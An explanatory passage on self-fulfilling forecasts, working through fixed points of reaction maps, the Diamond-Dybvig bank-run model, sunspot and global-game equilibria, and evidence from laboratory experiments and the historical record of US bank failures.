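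The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once, however steep it is. For example, f(p) = 1 − p has a single fixed point despite a slope of −1. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Hermits make the curve fall and trackers make it rise, so a population can have several self-fulfilling forecasts only if it includes enough trackers. Even if everyone is a tracker, there may be just one such forecast if they respond weakly.

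A slope of 1 is also the threshold in an economic theory of how people reason about one another. Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) recall Roger Guesnerie's 1992 result for a class of models in which the outcome depends on people's average belief about it. If the outcome changes by less than one unit for each unit change in average belief, and everybody knows this and knows that the others know it, reasoning alone leads them all to the same expectation. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, where p is now what people expect. Whatever they expect, the chance will be between 0.3 and 0.5. Once they all realize this, they can only expect something in that range, so the chance must be between 0.36 and 0.4. The next round of reasoning narrows the range to between 0.372 and 0.38, and repeating it indefinitely leaves only the fixed point, 0.375. With a slope above 1, the range would not shrink.

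People who could reason in this way would hardly need a published forecast. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and similarly concluded that a public prediction will have no substantial effect unless it rests on inside information. In Muth's basic example, farmers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price, so the curve falls, crosses the diagonal once, and the theory makes one prediction. Where the curve crosses the diagonal several times, people who know the theory still don't know which of its predictions to expect. A forecast without inside information could then have a large effect, simply because everyone would know which prediction the others have read.

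### The bank-run map

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate several self-fulfilling forecasts with a formula for the newspaper and the bank:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The formula is illustrative and does not come from data on any real bank. A forecast is a fixed point when the part after the minus sign is zero, so one of the three brackets must be zero. The self-fulfilling forecasts are therefore 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper prints "10 percent", the chance of a run is 10 percent, and the same holds for 60 and 90 percent.

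Any other forecast is inaccurate. A forecast of 0.5, for example, gives

f(0.5) = 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.5 − 0.024 = 0.476.

Suppose the editor drafts "50 percent", works out that this forecast would make the chance 47.6 percent, and changes the draft to match. The new figure is also too high, since f(0.476) is about 0.446. A draft of 0.7 is too low, because f(0.7) = 0.718. The table shows the draft after further corrections.

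| Number of corrections | First draft 0.5 | First draft 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

The drafts move away from 0.6 on both sides because of the slope of f there. At a fixed point, this slope is the factor by which one correction multiplies a small error. The slope at 0.1 is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the other two brackets, evaluated at 0.1.

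- At 0.1 the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4.
- At 0.6 it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225.
- At 0.9 it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64.

If a draft is one percentage point away from 0.1, one correction reduces the gap to about 0.4 points. If it is one point away from 0.6, one correction widens the gap to more than 1.2 points. A fixed point is *stable* if repeated correction brings nearby forecasts back to it, as with 0.1 and 0.9, and *unstable* if it drives them away, as with 0.6. An editor who repeatedly corrects a draft will end up at 0.1 if it starts anywhere below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. Developers who regularly retrain a machine-learning model on the results of its own predictions are correcting it in much the same way.

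A forecast of 0.6 is unstable but still accurate. If the newspaper prints exactly "60 percent", the chance of a run is exactly 60 percent. An editor who solves the equation will find this forecast along with the other two, but one who just corrects drafts will find it only by starting there. When f is continuous, an unstable fixed point must lie between any two consecutive stable ones, because the curve is below the diagonal just above the lower one and above the diagonal just below the higher one. A town where both a low and a high forecast are self-fulfilling and stable therefore has at least three self-fulfilling forecasts.

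In practice, it could be hard to tell the accurate forecasts from the others. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, and no forecast on this map is wrong by more than 8.1. If the newspaper printed "50 percent" every Friday, it would take about 1,700 weeks, or 33 years, for the error to be twice as large as the typical chance variation in the record.

Small changes can also remove some of the fixed points. If the chance of a run on the bank were three percentage points lower after every forecast, the curve would no longer reach the diagonal near 0.6 or 0.9. The only self-fulfilling forecast left would be about 0.056.

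### When every forecast comes true

People sometimes wrongly conclude that if a forecast affects an event, whatever the forecaster announces will come true. In the bank-run map, only three forecasts are self-fulfilling, and other maps in which the forecast has just as much influence have only one.

| Reaction map | Chance after forecast 0 | Chance after forecast 0.5 | Chance after forecast 1 | Self-fulfilling forecasts |
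|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = p | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | All of them |
| The bank-run map | 0.081 | 0.476 | 0.946 | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |
| f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The map f(p) = p is the *identity map*, which returns every forecast unchanged. Suppose the mayor will close a bridge on Saturday if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and sets the proportion of red balls to match the newspaper's forecast. If the newspaper prints "37 percent", the chance of closure is 37 percent. Any other figure would also be accurate, so the editor doesn't need to know anything about bridges, and adjusting a draft to match the chance it would produce leaves it unchanged. In the town with the bank, by contrast, the editor has to know how depositors respond to find one of the three accurate figures.

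If the editor could print only "run" or "no run", the first two rows of the table would look the same. Both of the newspaper's original forecasts were self-fulfilling, so *every* available forecast came true, and the reaction map was the identity map on the values 0 and 1. Once the editor can also print percentages, several forecasts can be self-fulfilling while others are not.

The identity map is also much more fragile. If its slope falls from 1 to 0.9 while the middle stays where it is, it becomes the map in the last row, where only one forecast is accurate. Muth's price equation has the same special case. Its expected price is the ordinary equilibrium price unless the ratio of two coefficients, for supply and demand, is −1. At that ratio every expected price would turn out correct on average, but supply would have to respond to price in the opposite direction from usual, by exactly the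 right amount. The three crossings of the bank-run map don't need such a coincidence, since they remain if the whole curve moves up or down by one percentage point.

In the last row, the forecaster can move the chance from 5 percent to 95 percent, a slightly wider range than on the bank-run map, but a forecast of 0 or 1 would still be inaccurate. A forecast may therefore shift the odds a great deal even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. So evidence that a forecast changed what happened doesn't show that a different forecast would also have come true.

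Calibration does not help to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. With the mayor's urn, a newspaper is perfectly calibrated whether it prints "50 percent" every week or "0 percent" every week. The bridge stays open if it prints "0 percent", but if it prints "50 percent", readers never know whether they will be able to cross.

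## Bank runs and sunspot equilibria in economic theory

In Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, the self-fulfilling forecasts follow from what depositors stand to gain and lose, rather than from a formula chosen for illustration. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), they set out to explain how a healthy bank can suffer a run and why people deposit money in banks that are exposed to runs. They shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics with Ben Bernanke, largely for this work.

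### One bank and a hundred depositors

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, illustrates the model with simple numbers. A hundred people have 1 each to invest. An investment returns 1 if its owner cashes it in early and 2 if the owner waits. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and the other 75 can wait. At the start, nobody knows which group they will be in. They can't prove it afterwards either, so no insurer will sell a policy against needing the money early.

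People who invest on their own get 1 if they are unlucky and 2 if they are lucky. The bank offers everyone a choice between 1.28 early and about 1.81 late. This lowers the average payout from 1.75 to 1.68 but narrows the gap between lucky and unlucky people's payouts, so sufficiently cautious people prefer it. Diamond measures the benefit of receiving an amount c as 1 − 1/c, which rises more and more slowly as c grows. On this measure, the bank's offer is worth 0.391 on average, compared with 0.375 for investing alone. No other early payment the bank could afford would do better than 1.28.

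The bank invests all 100. When 25 depositors withdraw 1.28 each, it has to cash in 32 of that investment. The remaining 68 grow to 136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors 1.81.

However, the bank can't tell who needs the money. A patient depositor can also withdraw early and keep the cash, and whether they gain by this depends on how many others do it. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait receives 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f), or nothing if the money has run out.

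| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets cashed in early | Late value of the remaining assets | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 136.0 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 97.6 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 73.0 | 54.1 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 89.6 | 20.8 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better when it brings more than 1.28, and the two choices are equally good when exactly 56.25 percent withdraw. Suppose the newspaper forecasts that 25 depositors will withdraw. The patient ones see that waiting will bring them 1.81, so they wait, and exactly 25 people withdraw. If the newspaper forecasts that all 100 will withdraw, the patient ones see that waiting will bring them nothing, so they join the queue, and all 100 withdraw. Economists call each of these outcomes a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

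The reaction map here gives the number of withdrawals that each forecast would produce. It returns 25 for any forecast below 56.25 percent of the depositors and 100 for any forecast above. The self-fulfilling forecasts of 25 and 100 are both stable, since a forecast of 27 leads to 25 withdrawals and a forecast of 99 leads to 100. A continuous map would need an unstable fixed point between them, but this one jumps from below the diagonal to above it. At exactly 56.25 percent, the patient depositors would be indifferent between withdrawing and waiting, so that forecast could also come true if the right share of them withdrew. Diamond and Dybvig exclude such mixed cases as having no economic meaning.

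In a run, the bank pays 1.28 to each of the first 78 people in the queue and has almost nothing for the remaining 22. The average payment is 1, but every depositor risks getting almost nothing. Without a bank, everyone would have had at least 1 for certain, and patient depositors would have had 2. In this model, the bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 for early withdrawals, but then depositors would have no reason to use it, because they could get that much on their own.

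Merton's story depends on a false rumor of insolvency. Here a run can happen even though the bank's assets are completely safe, and even if every depositor knows it. We need evidence from experiments and bank failures to tell whether actual runs start this way.

### Insurance that nobody has to claim

Suppose the government guarantees every depositor 1.28 early or 1.81 late, however many others withdraw. A patient depositor then gets more by waiting, whatever the newspaper prints. Only the 25 who need their money withdraw it, and the bank pays them out of its own assets, so the government pays nothing. The reaction map now returns 25 for every forecast, so "25 will withdraw" is the only self-fulfilling forecast left, and "everyone will withdraw" would be false if printed.

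The guarantee works only if depositors believe it. If all 100 depositors withdrew, the bank would owe 128 and have 100. A government can cover the difference by taxation, and can even tax those who have just withdrawn, whereas a private insurer would need large reserves to make the same promise credible. A law also commits the government to pay. Diamond and Dybvig point out that if a central bank instead decides case by case whether to rescue a bank, a run can start because depositors doubt that it will.

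Banks used to stop runs by *suspending convertibility*, or refusing to pay out any more cash. In the example, the bank could announce that it will close its counter after 25 withdrawals. Anyone who waits is then certain to get 1.81, so the patient depositors wait and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Any limit between 25 and 56 withdrawals would prevent the run. But the limit is harmless only because the bank knows that exactly 25 people will need money. If that number varies, a strict limit will sometimes shut out people who need theirs.

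Deposit insurance can still work when the number of depositors who need their money early varies, but then the government may have to collect the tax that funds it, and a badly designed tax could do more harm than the insurance does good. The model also leaves out the bank's choice of investments. A bank manager whose depositors are insured may take more risk, so Diamond and Dybvig expected that deposit insurance would have to come with regulation.

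### A coin toss that decides between run and calm

Without insurance, nothing in the example determines which of the two outcomes will happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might decide whether to withdraw based on something they can all observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots".

The term *sunspot* alludes to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain the business cycle by the sunspot cycle. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) gave the word its modern meaning. They call an economy's endowments, preferences and production possibilities its *fundamentals*. A variable is *intrinsic* if it affects the fundamentals and *extrinsic* if it does not, and a *sunspot* is an extrinsic random variable. Jevons's sunspots would have been intrinsic if they had changed the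 harvest. Sunspots *matter* if at least one person's consumption depends on whether they appear. A *sunspot equilibrium* is an equilibrium in which sunspots matter even though everyone is rational and has correct expectations.

A coin toss can serve this purpose for the bank. After the hundred people make their deposits, the mayor tosses a fair coin while they all watch. Each depositor expects a run if it lands heads and no run if it lands tails.

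- After heads, a patient depositor expects the other 99 to withdraw. Waiting would bring nothing, and joining the queue gives a 78 percent chance of 1.28. So the depositor withdraws, as does everyone else.
- After tails, the depositor expects 25 withdrawals. Waiting brings 1.81 and withdrawing brings 1.28, so the depositor waits, as do the other patient ones.

The coin determines whether the bank survives, even though it changes nothing about the bank itself. Nobody is making a mistake, since 50 percent is an accurate forecast of a run before the toss, and "run" is accurate after heads. But the depositors could just as consistently run on tails instead, or ignore the coin and never run. If the mayor rolled a die and they ran only on a six, the chance of a run would be one in six.

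The mayor has to toss the coin after people have made their deposits because nobody would put money in a bank that was certain to suffer a run. To address this limit on the theory, *Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Peck and Shell, 2003) includes the decision to deposit and lets the bank choose its contract knowing that a run is possible. In the paper's example with two depositors, the bank accepts the risk as long as the chance of a sunspot-driven run is below about 0.9 percent. If the chance is higher, the bank does better to cut the first early payment on a deposit of 3 from 3.1481 to 3.1463, which is just enough to leave depositors no reason to run. A fair coin therefore could not cause runs on that bank, but the example still shows that fully rational people may accept a small chance of a run that has no cause in the fundamentals.

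### Several equilibria and a signal that selects one

The bank example has two equilibria even if there is no coin. The depositors might all expect calm out of habit, in which case there would never be a run. The proof that both equilibria exist does not support the further claim that some signal decides between them.

A signal can also create an equilibrium that would not exist without it. An appendix to Cass and Shell's paper describes an economy that has only one equilibrium when people ignore sunspots, and a further equilibrium in which sunspots affect what people consume. Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, complains that popularizers describe sunspot equilibria as mere lotteries over the ordinary ones, which they typically are not. The coin toss at the bank is an especially simple case because it only selects between equilibria that would exist anyway.

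Sunspots matter only in some economies. In Cass and Shell's model, the total amount of goods is the same with or without sunspots. If cautious people agree about how likely sunspots are, and all of them can trade insurance in advance, none will let their consumption depend on sunspots, because that would add risk without any reward. Cass and Shell found that this argument fails if some people cannot take part in the trading, such as those born after the sunspots appear. Costas Azariadis's 1981 paper "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies" had already shown that sunspots could drive lasting fluctuations in an economy of overlapping generations in which people choose how much to work.

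A signal can determine whether a run happens only if depositors expect each other to respond to it in the same way. Duffy and Fisher (2005) found that sunspots affected laboratory markets only if the traders shared an understanding of what the sunspots meant. Nobody needs to believe that the signal contains information about the bank. Diamond notes that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many readers knew the story was inaccurate, because those readers might expect others to withdraw.

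The theory puts almost no limit on how likely a run is. Mitkov (2025), in *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, shows for a general class of such games that if everyone sees the sunspot perfectly, the chance of a run can be any number in an interval, so a government can't work out how a new policy would change that chance. The theory also gives no reason why weak banks should have more runs than strong ones.

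Some economists see having several equilibria as a serious weakness of the model. Dybvig's Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), calls it an important feature, and Dybvig's personal web page describes it as "not a defect". A real bank's survival may depend on more than its fundamentals, and a model with a single equilibrium would then leave something out. This defense works only if the several equilibria survive small changes in the assumptions, and economists have argued in a large body of work that they do not.

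### How slightly noisy information removes an equilibrium

In the examples so far, every depositor knows exactly how sound the bank is and knows that the others know it too. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player has slightly different information, which they called *global games*. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea in 1998 to currency crises, where speculators are in much the same position as depositors. If a government has reserves of 10 to defend its exchange rate and two traders have 6 each to sell, the exchange rate breaks only if both sell. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied the method to the Diamond–Dybvig bank in 2005.

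A simpler bank shows the reasoning. Its *strength* is the percentage of depositors whose withdrawals it can survive. A bank with a strength below 0 fails even if everyone waits, and one with a strength of 100 or more survives even if everyone withdraws. Depositors who withdraw end up 3 units better off than those who wait if the bank fails, and 1 unit worse off if it survives. Withdrawing is therefore better whenever the chance of failure is more than 25 percent. If everyone knew that the strength was 60, a run and calm would each be self-fulfilling.

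Now suppose each depositor has only a private reading of the bank's strength, which may be up to one point too high or too low. All errors in this range are equally likely, and each depositor's error is independent of the others'. Before the readings, depositors considered every strength from well below 0 to well above 100 equally likely.

A depositor with a reading of 0 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bank's strength is below 0, in which case it will fail whatever anyone does. That chance is above 25 percent, so the depositor runs. Depositors with any other reading below 0.5 run for the same reason.

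A depositor with a reading of 1 knows that the bank's strength is between 0 and 2, so it would survive if everyone waited. But the depositor can work out that everyone with a reading below 0.5 will run, and that these withdrawals alone will make the bank fail if its strength is below about 1.47. There is about a 74 percent chance that it is, so the depositor runs too. By the same reasoning, everyone with a reading below about 1.97 should run. Others can work this out too, so people with slightly higher readings should also run, and so on.

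A similar chain of reasoning starts from the high readings. Depositors with readings above 100.5 are at least 75 percent sure that the bank would survive even if everyone ran, so they wait. Depositors with slightly lower readings can count on those above 100.5 to wait, which makes it safe for them to wait too.

The table shows how far the two chains have come after further rounds of reasoning.

| Further rounds | Run if the reading is below | Wait if the reading is above |
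|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 65.1 | 79.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

Each round follows the same rule. If everyone with a reading below k runs, the bank fails if its strength is below (k + 1)/1.02, and running is then the better choice for anyone with a reading below (k + 1)/1.02 + 0.5. This rule has a slope of 1/1.02, slightly less than 1, so it has only one fixed point, at 75.5. The two chains meet there, so there is no reading at which both choices remain reasonable. A bank fails if its strength is below 75 and survives if it is above 75.

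A shorter argument also gives the figure of 75. A depositor whose reading is exactly on the borderline between running and waiting doesn't know how it compares with the others. The share of people with lower readings, who will run, is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A bank with a strength of 75 fails if more than 75 percent run, so it has a 25 percent chance of failing. At that chance, running and waiting are equally good, as they must be for someone on the borderline. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so the answer stays at 75 even if the readings are almost perfect.

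The 400 rounds of reasoning are only a way to prove that there is no other equilibrium. Few depositors would reason through them all, but people might reach this equilibrium by trial and error.

In this theory, panics still happen. A bank with a strength of 60 would survive if everyone waited, yet it fails because nobody can rely on the others to wait. But the fundamentals now determine the outcome, so only one forecast for that bank is accurate. Goldstein and Pauzner could therefore calculate how likely a run is and how that likelihood depends on what the bank promises for early withdrawals. The usual proof did not quite fit their case, because it assumes that running becomes more attractive as more people run. This stops being true once the Diamond–Dybvig bank has run out of money, because each additional person in the queue then lowers everyone's chance of being paid.

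Mitkov applies the borderline argument to the sunspot itself. Each person now knows the fundamentals but sees the sunspot with a tiny error. A defender, such as a government, prepares more thoroughly the more likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose that attacking costs 1 and succeeds if at least half the people join in. A successful attack pays each attacker 4 if the defender expected no attack, falling steadily to 1.5 if the defender was certain of one. With a perfectly visible sunspot, any chance of an attack from 0 to 100 percent is possible. With tiny errors, a person on the borderline thinks there is an even chance that at least half the others will join, so attacking and not attacking are equally good only if success pays 2, which happens when the chance of an attack is 80 percent. This is the only possible chance if people respond to the sunspot at all, although whether an attack happens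 on a particular day still depends on the sunspot.

### Public information and the return of several equilibria

The borderline depositor in the global game could not tell how their own reading of the bank's strength compared with everyone else's, but public information gives depositors a clue. If a newspaper prints an estimate, a depositor whose reading is far below it has reason to think that most others have higher readings.

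Suppose the newspaper prints an estimate of 60, and the estimate and the private readings are all typically wrong by about 5 points, with errors that follow the usual bell curve. A depositor's best guess is halfway between the printed figure and their own reading. If everyone expects calm, the bank fails only if its strength is below 0. A depositor would need a private reading of about −55 to think this has a 25 percent chance, and practically nobody will have one, so everyone waits and the bank survives. If everyone instead expects a panic, the bank survives only if its strength is at least 100. A depositor would need a reading of about 145 to risk waiting, so everyone runs and the bank fails. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling again.

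How inaccurate public information must be to guarantee a single equilibrium depends on how accurate private information is. If errors are normally distributed and strength is measured from 0 to 1, there is only one equilibrium when the variance of the public error is at least the standard deviation of the private error divided by √(2π) (about 2.5). If private readings are typically wrong by 0.05, or 5 points, the printed estimate must typically be wrong by at least 14 points. A more accurate estimate leaves two stable outcomes for some printed figures. Public information can therefore bring back several equilibria even when it is much less accurate than each depositor's private information.

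For any fixed public estimate, sufficiently accurate private readings will again leave just one equilibrium. A defender of global games could therefore reply that people who follow a bank closely will know enough to rule out all but one. But the accuracy of public information is often not fixed. Andrew Atkeson objected in 2001 that prices in financial markets are public and reflect what traders privately know. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that as traders' private information improves, the price can become accurate enough to restore several equilibria. That same year, Christian Hellwig and two coauthors reached a similar conclusion about currency crises.

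The global-games argument is therefore strongest where people have little to go on except their own impressions. With a published forecast, all the depositors read the same figure and know that the others have read it too. The forecast may carry information about the bank's strength, and it can also work as a sunspot, since each depositor can infer from it what the others are now likely to expect. The small errors that Mitkov's theory describes matter less here than with a vague market mood, because all the depositors read the same words, although they may still interpret them differently.

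A forecast can override the dividing line of 75 in the example. Suppose the editor knows the bank's exact strength and prints "run" if it is below 40 and "no run" otherwise, and the depositors know this policy and expect each other to heed the forecast. After "run", they know that the bank cannot survive if everyone withdraws, so they all withdraw. After "no run", they know that it will survive if everyone waits, so they all wait. The forecast is always correct, and it would also be correct if the editor drew the line at 90 or anywhere else between 0 and 100. A bank with a strength of 60 would survive if the line were at 40 and fail if it were at 90.

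## Evidence from experiments, bank failures and market-moving predictions

We can work out what would follow each forecast about an imagined bank, but when a newspaper prints one forecast about a real bank, nobody sees what would have followed the other.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank. The bank's share price falls that morning, and a week later the depositors run. The fall in price shows that investors were worried, perhaps because of the forecast, or perhaps because they had heard the same bad news as the newspaper. The run shows that the forecast was accurate. But if the depositors would have run even after a forecast of calm, "run" was the only self-fulfilling forecast. To show that there were two self-fulfilling forecasts, we would need evidence that a forecast of calm would also have come true.

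The most direct way to get such evidence is to give similar people in the same situation one of the two forecasts at random. Economists have done this in laboratories.

### Announcements in the laboratory

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) set up markets with five buyers and five sellers. Buyers' values and sellers' costs for each unit of the good were high when the market price was 150 or more, and low when it was below 150. If traders all expected a high price, they would therefore produce one, and likewise for a low price. Before each round, the experimenters publicly tossed a coin and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low".

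When the traders submitted sealed bids and offers and a single price cleared the market, the price matched the forecast every time. When they could see each other's bids and offers, the price followed the forecast only occasionally. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and Duffy and Fisher think that visible bids gave them a chance to push the price toward the one they preferred. Even with sealed bids, the coin toss no longer coordinated the traders when the experimenters announced "sunshine" or "rain" instead of a price forecast.

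A public signal is especially powerful when people have no other reason to prefer one outcome. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) had 288 students in Berlin play a game in pairs for 80 rounds, changing partners within a group of six. Both players chose a whole number from 0 to 100 without consulting each other. In the rounds that counted for payment, each player earned 2 euros if they both chose the same number, whatever it was. They earned less the further apart their numbers were, and nothing if one chose 0 and the other 100.

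Without a signal, every group soon settled on 50. This is the cautious choice, since the other player's number can't be more than 50 away. In another version, the computer showed both players the same random number, either 0 or 100. The students knew it had no effect on their pay, yet every group came to follow it. In the last ten rounds, their choices were on average 49.82 away from 50. The students learned to follow the signal without the training that earlier experimenters had given their subjects.

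Private signals had much less effect. When each player saw a separate random number and the two numbers agreed only 62.5 percent of the time, all the groups went back to 50. When the numbers agreed 90.5 percent of the time, two groups followed their signals. This is not an equilibrium, because someone whose partner follows the signal does better by choosing a number slightly closer to 50. But the gain was only from 1.81 to 1.83 euros, so the students may not have thought it worth working out.

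Students relied less on a public signal when they also had a private one. Their choices were then on average 31.6 away from 50, compared with 46.7 when they had only the public signal. Depositors with private tips about a bank may likewise pay less attention to the newspaper.

### Forecasts of a run on a laboratory bank

In the Berlin game, any number was as good as any other as long as both players chose it. Bank depositors, however, face a conflict, because they are all better off if nobody runs but withdrawing is safer. Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, tested random forecasts in a bank-run game with this conflict. Ten people each start a round with 1 unit in the bank and decide at the same time whether to withdraw it or wait. Nobody needs the money early. If they all wait, each gets 2, and if they all withdraw, each gets 1.

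Before every decision, a forecast of many or few withdrawals appeared on everyone's screen. According to Arifovic and Jiang's 2014 working paper, the instructions explained that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no better than the subjects what people would do. In six practice rounds, the experimenters fixed the number of withdrawals so that the forecasts came true.

In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, waiting paid depositors more than withdrawing only if a large enough share of them waited. They tested three values of this required share, with six sessions of 50 paid rounds for each.

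| Share who must wait for waiting to pay better | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many | Sessions that followed the forecasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 70 percent | 0.36 to 2.14 | 7.79 to 8.54 | 4 of 6 |
| 90 percent | 8.09 | 8.78 | 0 of 6 |

The middle row gives the range of averages in the four sessions that followed the forecasts. In those sessions, the same ten people made both forecasts come true, switching between calm and a run as the random announcements changed.

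In theory, both forecasts are self-fulfilling at all three shares. But when only 20 percent had to wait, hardly anyone took a forecast of a run seriously, so it was false whenever it appeared. When 90 percent had to wait, hardly anyone trusted a forecast of calm. So two equilibria in a model do not guarantee that two forecasts would come true in practice. People may ignore one of the forecasts because they are sure that the others will.

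In the remaining two sessions at 70 percent, the subjects followed the forecasts for the first 20 rounds or so. But during two spells when the forecast was for few withdrawals, not enough of them stopped withdrawing to make it true. Later they ignored the forecasts and kept withdrawing. Apparently, a forecast that depends on people's trust can lose it quickly.

Real banks have far more than ten depositors. In *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,246 people and linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90. They also compared early-withdrawal payments of 1.54 and 1.33. At 1.54, waiting pays better only if fewer than 30 percent withdraw, as in the middle row of the table above. At 1.33, it pays better if fewer than half withdraw.

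They classified each group by what at least 80 percent of its members were doing in the last ten rounds.

| Payment for withdrawing early | Group size | Groups that ended in a run | Groups that ended up waiting | Groups that followed the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.54 | 78 to 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 78 to 90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

No large group ended up following the forecasts, though one mostly did until round 39, when the forecast changed and too few people went back to waiting. Anyone who knew the early payment could have predicted how the experiment would end for the large groups without looking at the announcements.

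The share of people who withdrew in the first paid round was similar in large and small groups, so the difference must have developed during play. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people in a large group are less sure what the others will do, which fits the answers to their questionnaire. Each member of a large group also has less influence. One person who switches to waiting changes the share of withdrawals by ten percentage points in a group of ten, but by only 1.25 points in a group of 80.

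Even the groups of ten responded less than they had in the earlier experiment. With the same payments and the same chance of the forecast changing from one round to the next, four of the six American groups had followed the forecasts throughout, but none of the six European groups was still following them at the end. The two small groups in the table that followed them saw forecasts that changed more often. With so few groups, chance may explain part of the difference, but random forecasts clearly have no dependable effect, even in a game with two equilibria.

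All of these subjects knew that the forecasts were random. Depositors would probably be more willing to follow a newspaper they trusted, but it would then be harder to tell whether they were reacting to the forecast itself or to the information behind it.

### A music chart turned upside down

People can use a popularity chart to guess what they will like, much as they would use a forecast, though it is not strictly one, and their choices then affect the chart. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a false chart could become true in this way. On their website, 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they wanted. The researchers later inverted the chart, so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular and vice versa.

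For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that had done badly gained downloads from their new position, and songs that had done well lost them. But the chart as a whole did not stay upside down, partly because the best songs eventually recovered. So a high or a low position could sustain itself for an average song, but a low position could not sustain itself for one of the best.

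Visitors' listening habits may explain this. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed data on about 14,000 users of such a music market and found that a song's apparent popularity affected whether people tried it, but not whether they downloaded it once they had heard it. Suppose 100 visitors try the song at the top of the chart and 20 percent of them download it, giving it 20 downloads. If only 40 visitors try the song at the bottom, more than half of them must download it for it to catch up. An outstanding song could therefore climb back from the bottom, but one that was only slightly better would stay there.

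*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a false lead could also correct itself. If enough people choose the better option despite its low popularity, they make it look more popular, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. The false lead shrinks with each round of choices until the better option moves ahead.

The same question arises for votes on a website, where researchers can also assign the initial signal at random. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 new comments and gave some a false up-vote, gave others a false down-vote, and left the rest unaltered. Comments with a false up-vote were more likely to receive further up-votes. Comments with a false down-vote attracted more down-votes but also more up-votes, so on balance they did about as well as the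 unaltered comments.

If we treat the false votes as forecasts of how readers would judge a comment, the favorable forecast helped bring about what it predicted, but the unfavorable one did not. Someone who tested only up-votes might have concluded that readers follow whatever vote they see first.

### What the record of bank failures can settle

Economists can't randomly assign forecasts of a run to real banks, so they have to use the historical record. For *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compiled data on most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. The data include 5,120 failures, according to the teaching notes *Bank Runs and Failures*, and cover periods with and without deposit insurance.

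Bank failures were common for much of this time. In an earlier version of the paper, Correia and colleagues calculated that 20.4 percent of national banks operating between 1863 and 1934 failed during those years, as did about 13 percent of commercial banks operating between 1935 and 2023.

Before they failed, banks typically had growing losses on their assets, became less solvent, and relied increasingly on expensive funding other than ordinary deposits. A few simple figures from their published accounts therefore predict failure well. Many banks that failed before deposit insurance suffered runs, but these banks were mostly weak too, so Correia and colleagues doubt that runs unrelated to fundamentals were important. The earlier version adds that even uninsured depositors tended to react slowly to a growing risk of failure.

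This is strong evidence against the idea that American banks often failed because of something like the mayor's coin toss. If they had, the accounts of failed banks would have looked much like those of the survivors. The evidence also suggests that Merton's story, in which a rumor destroys a flourishing bank, is unusual.

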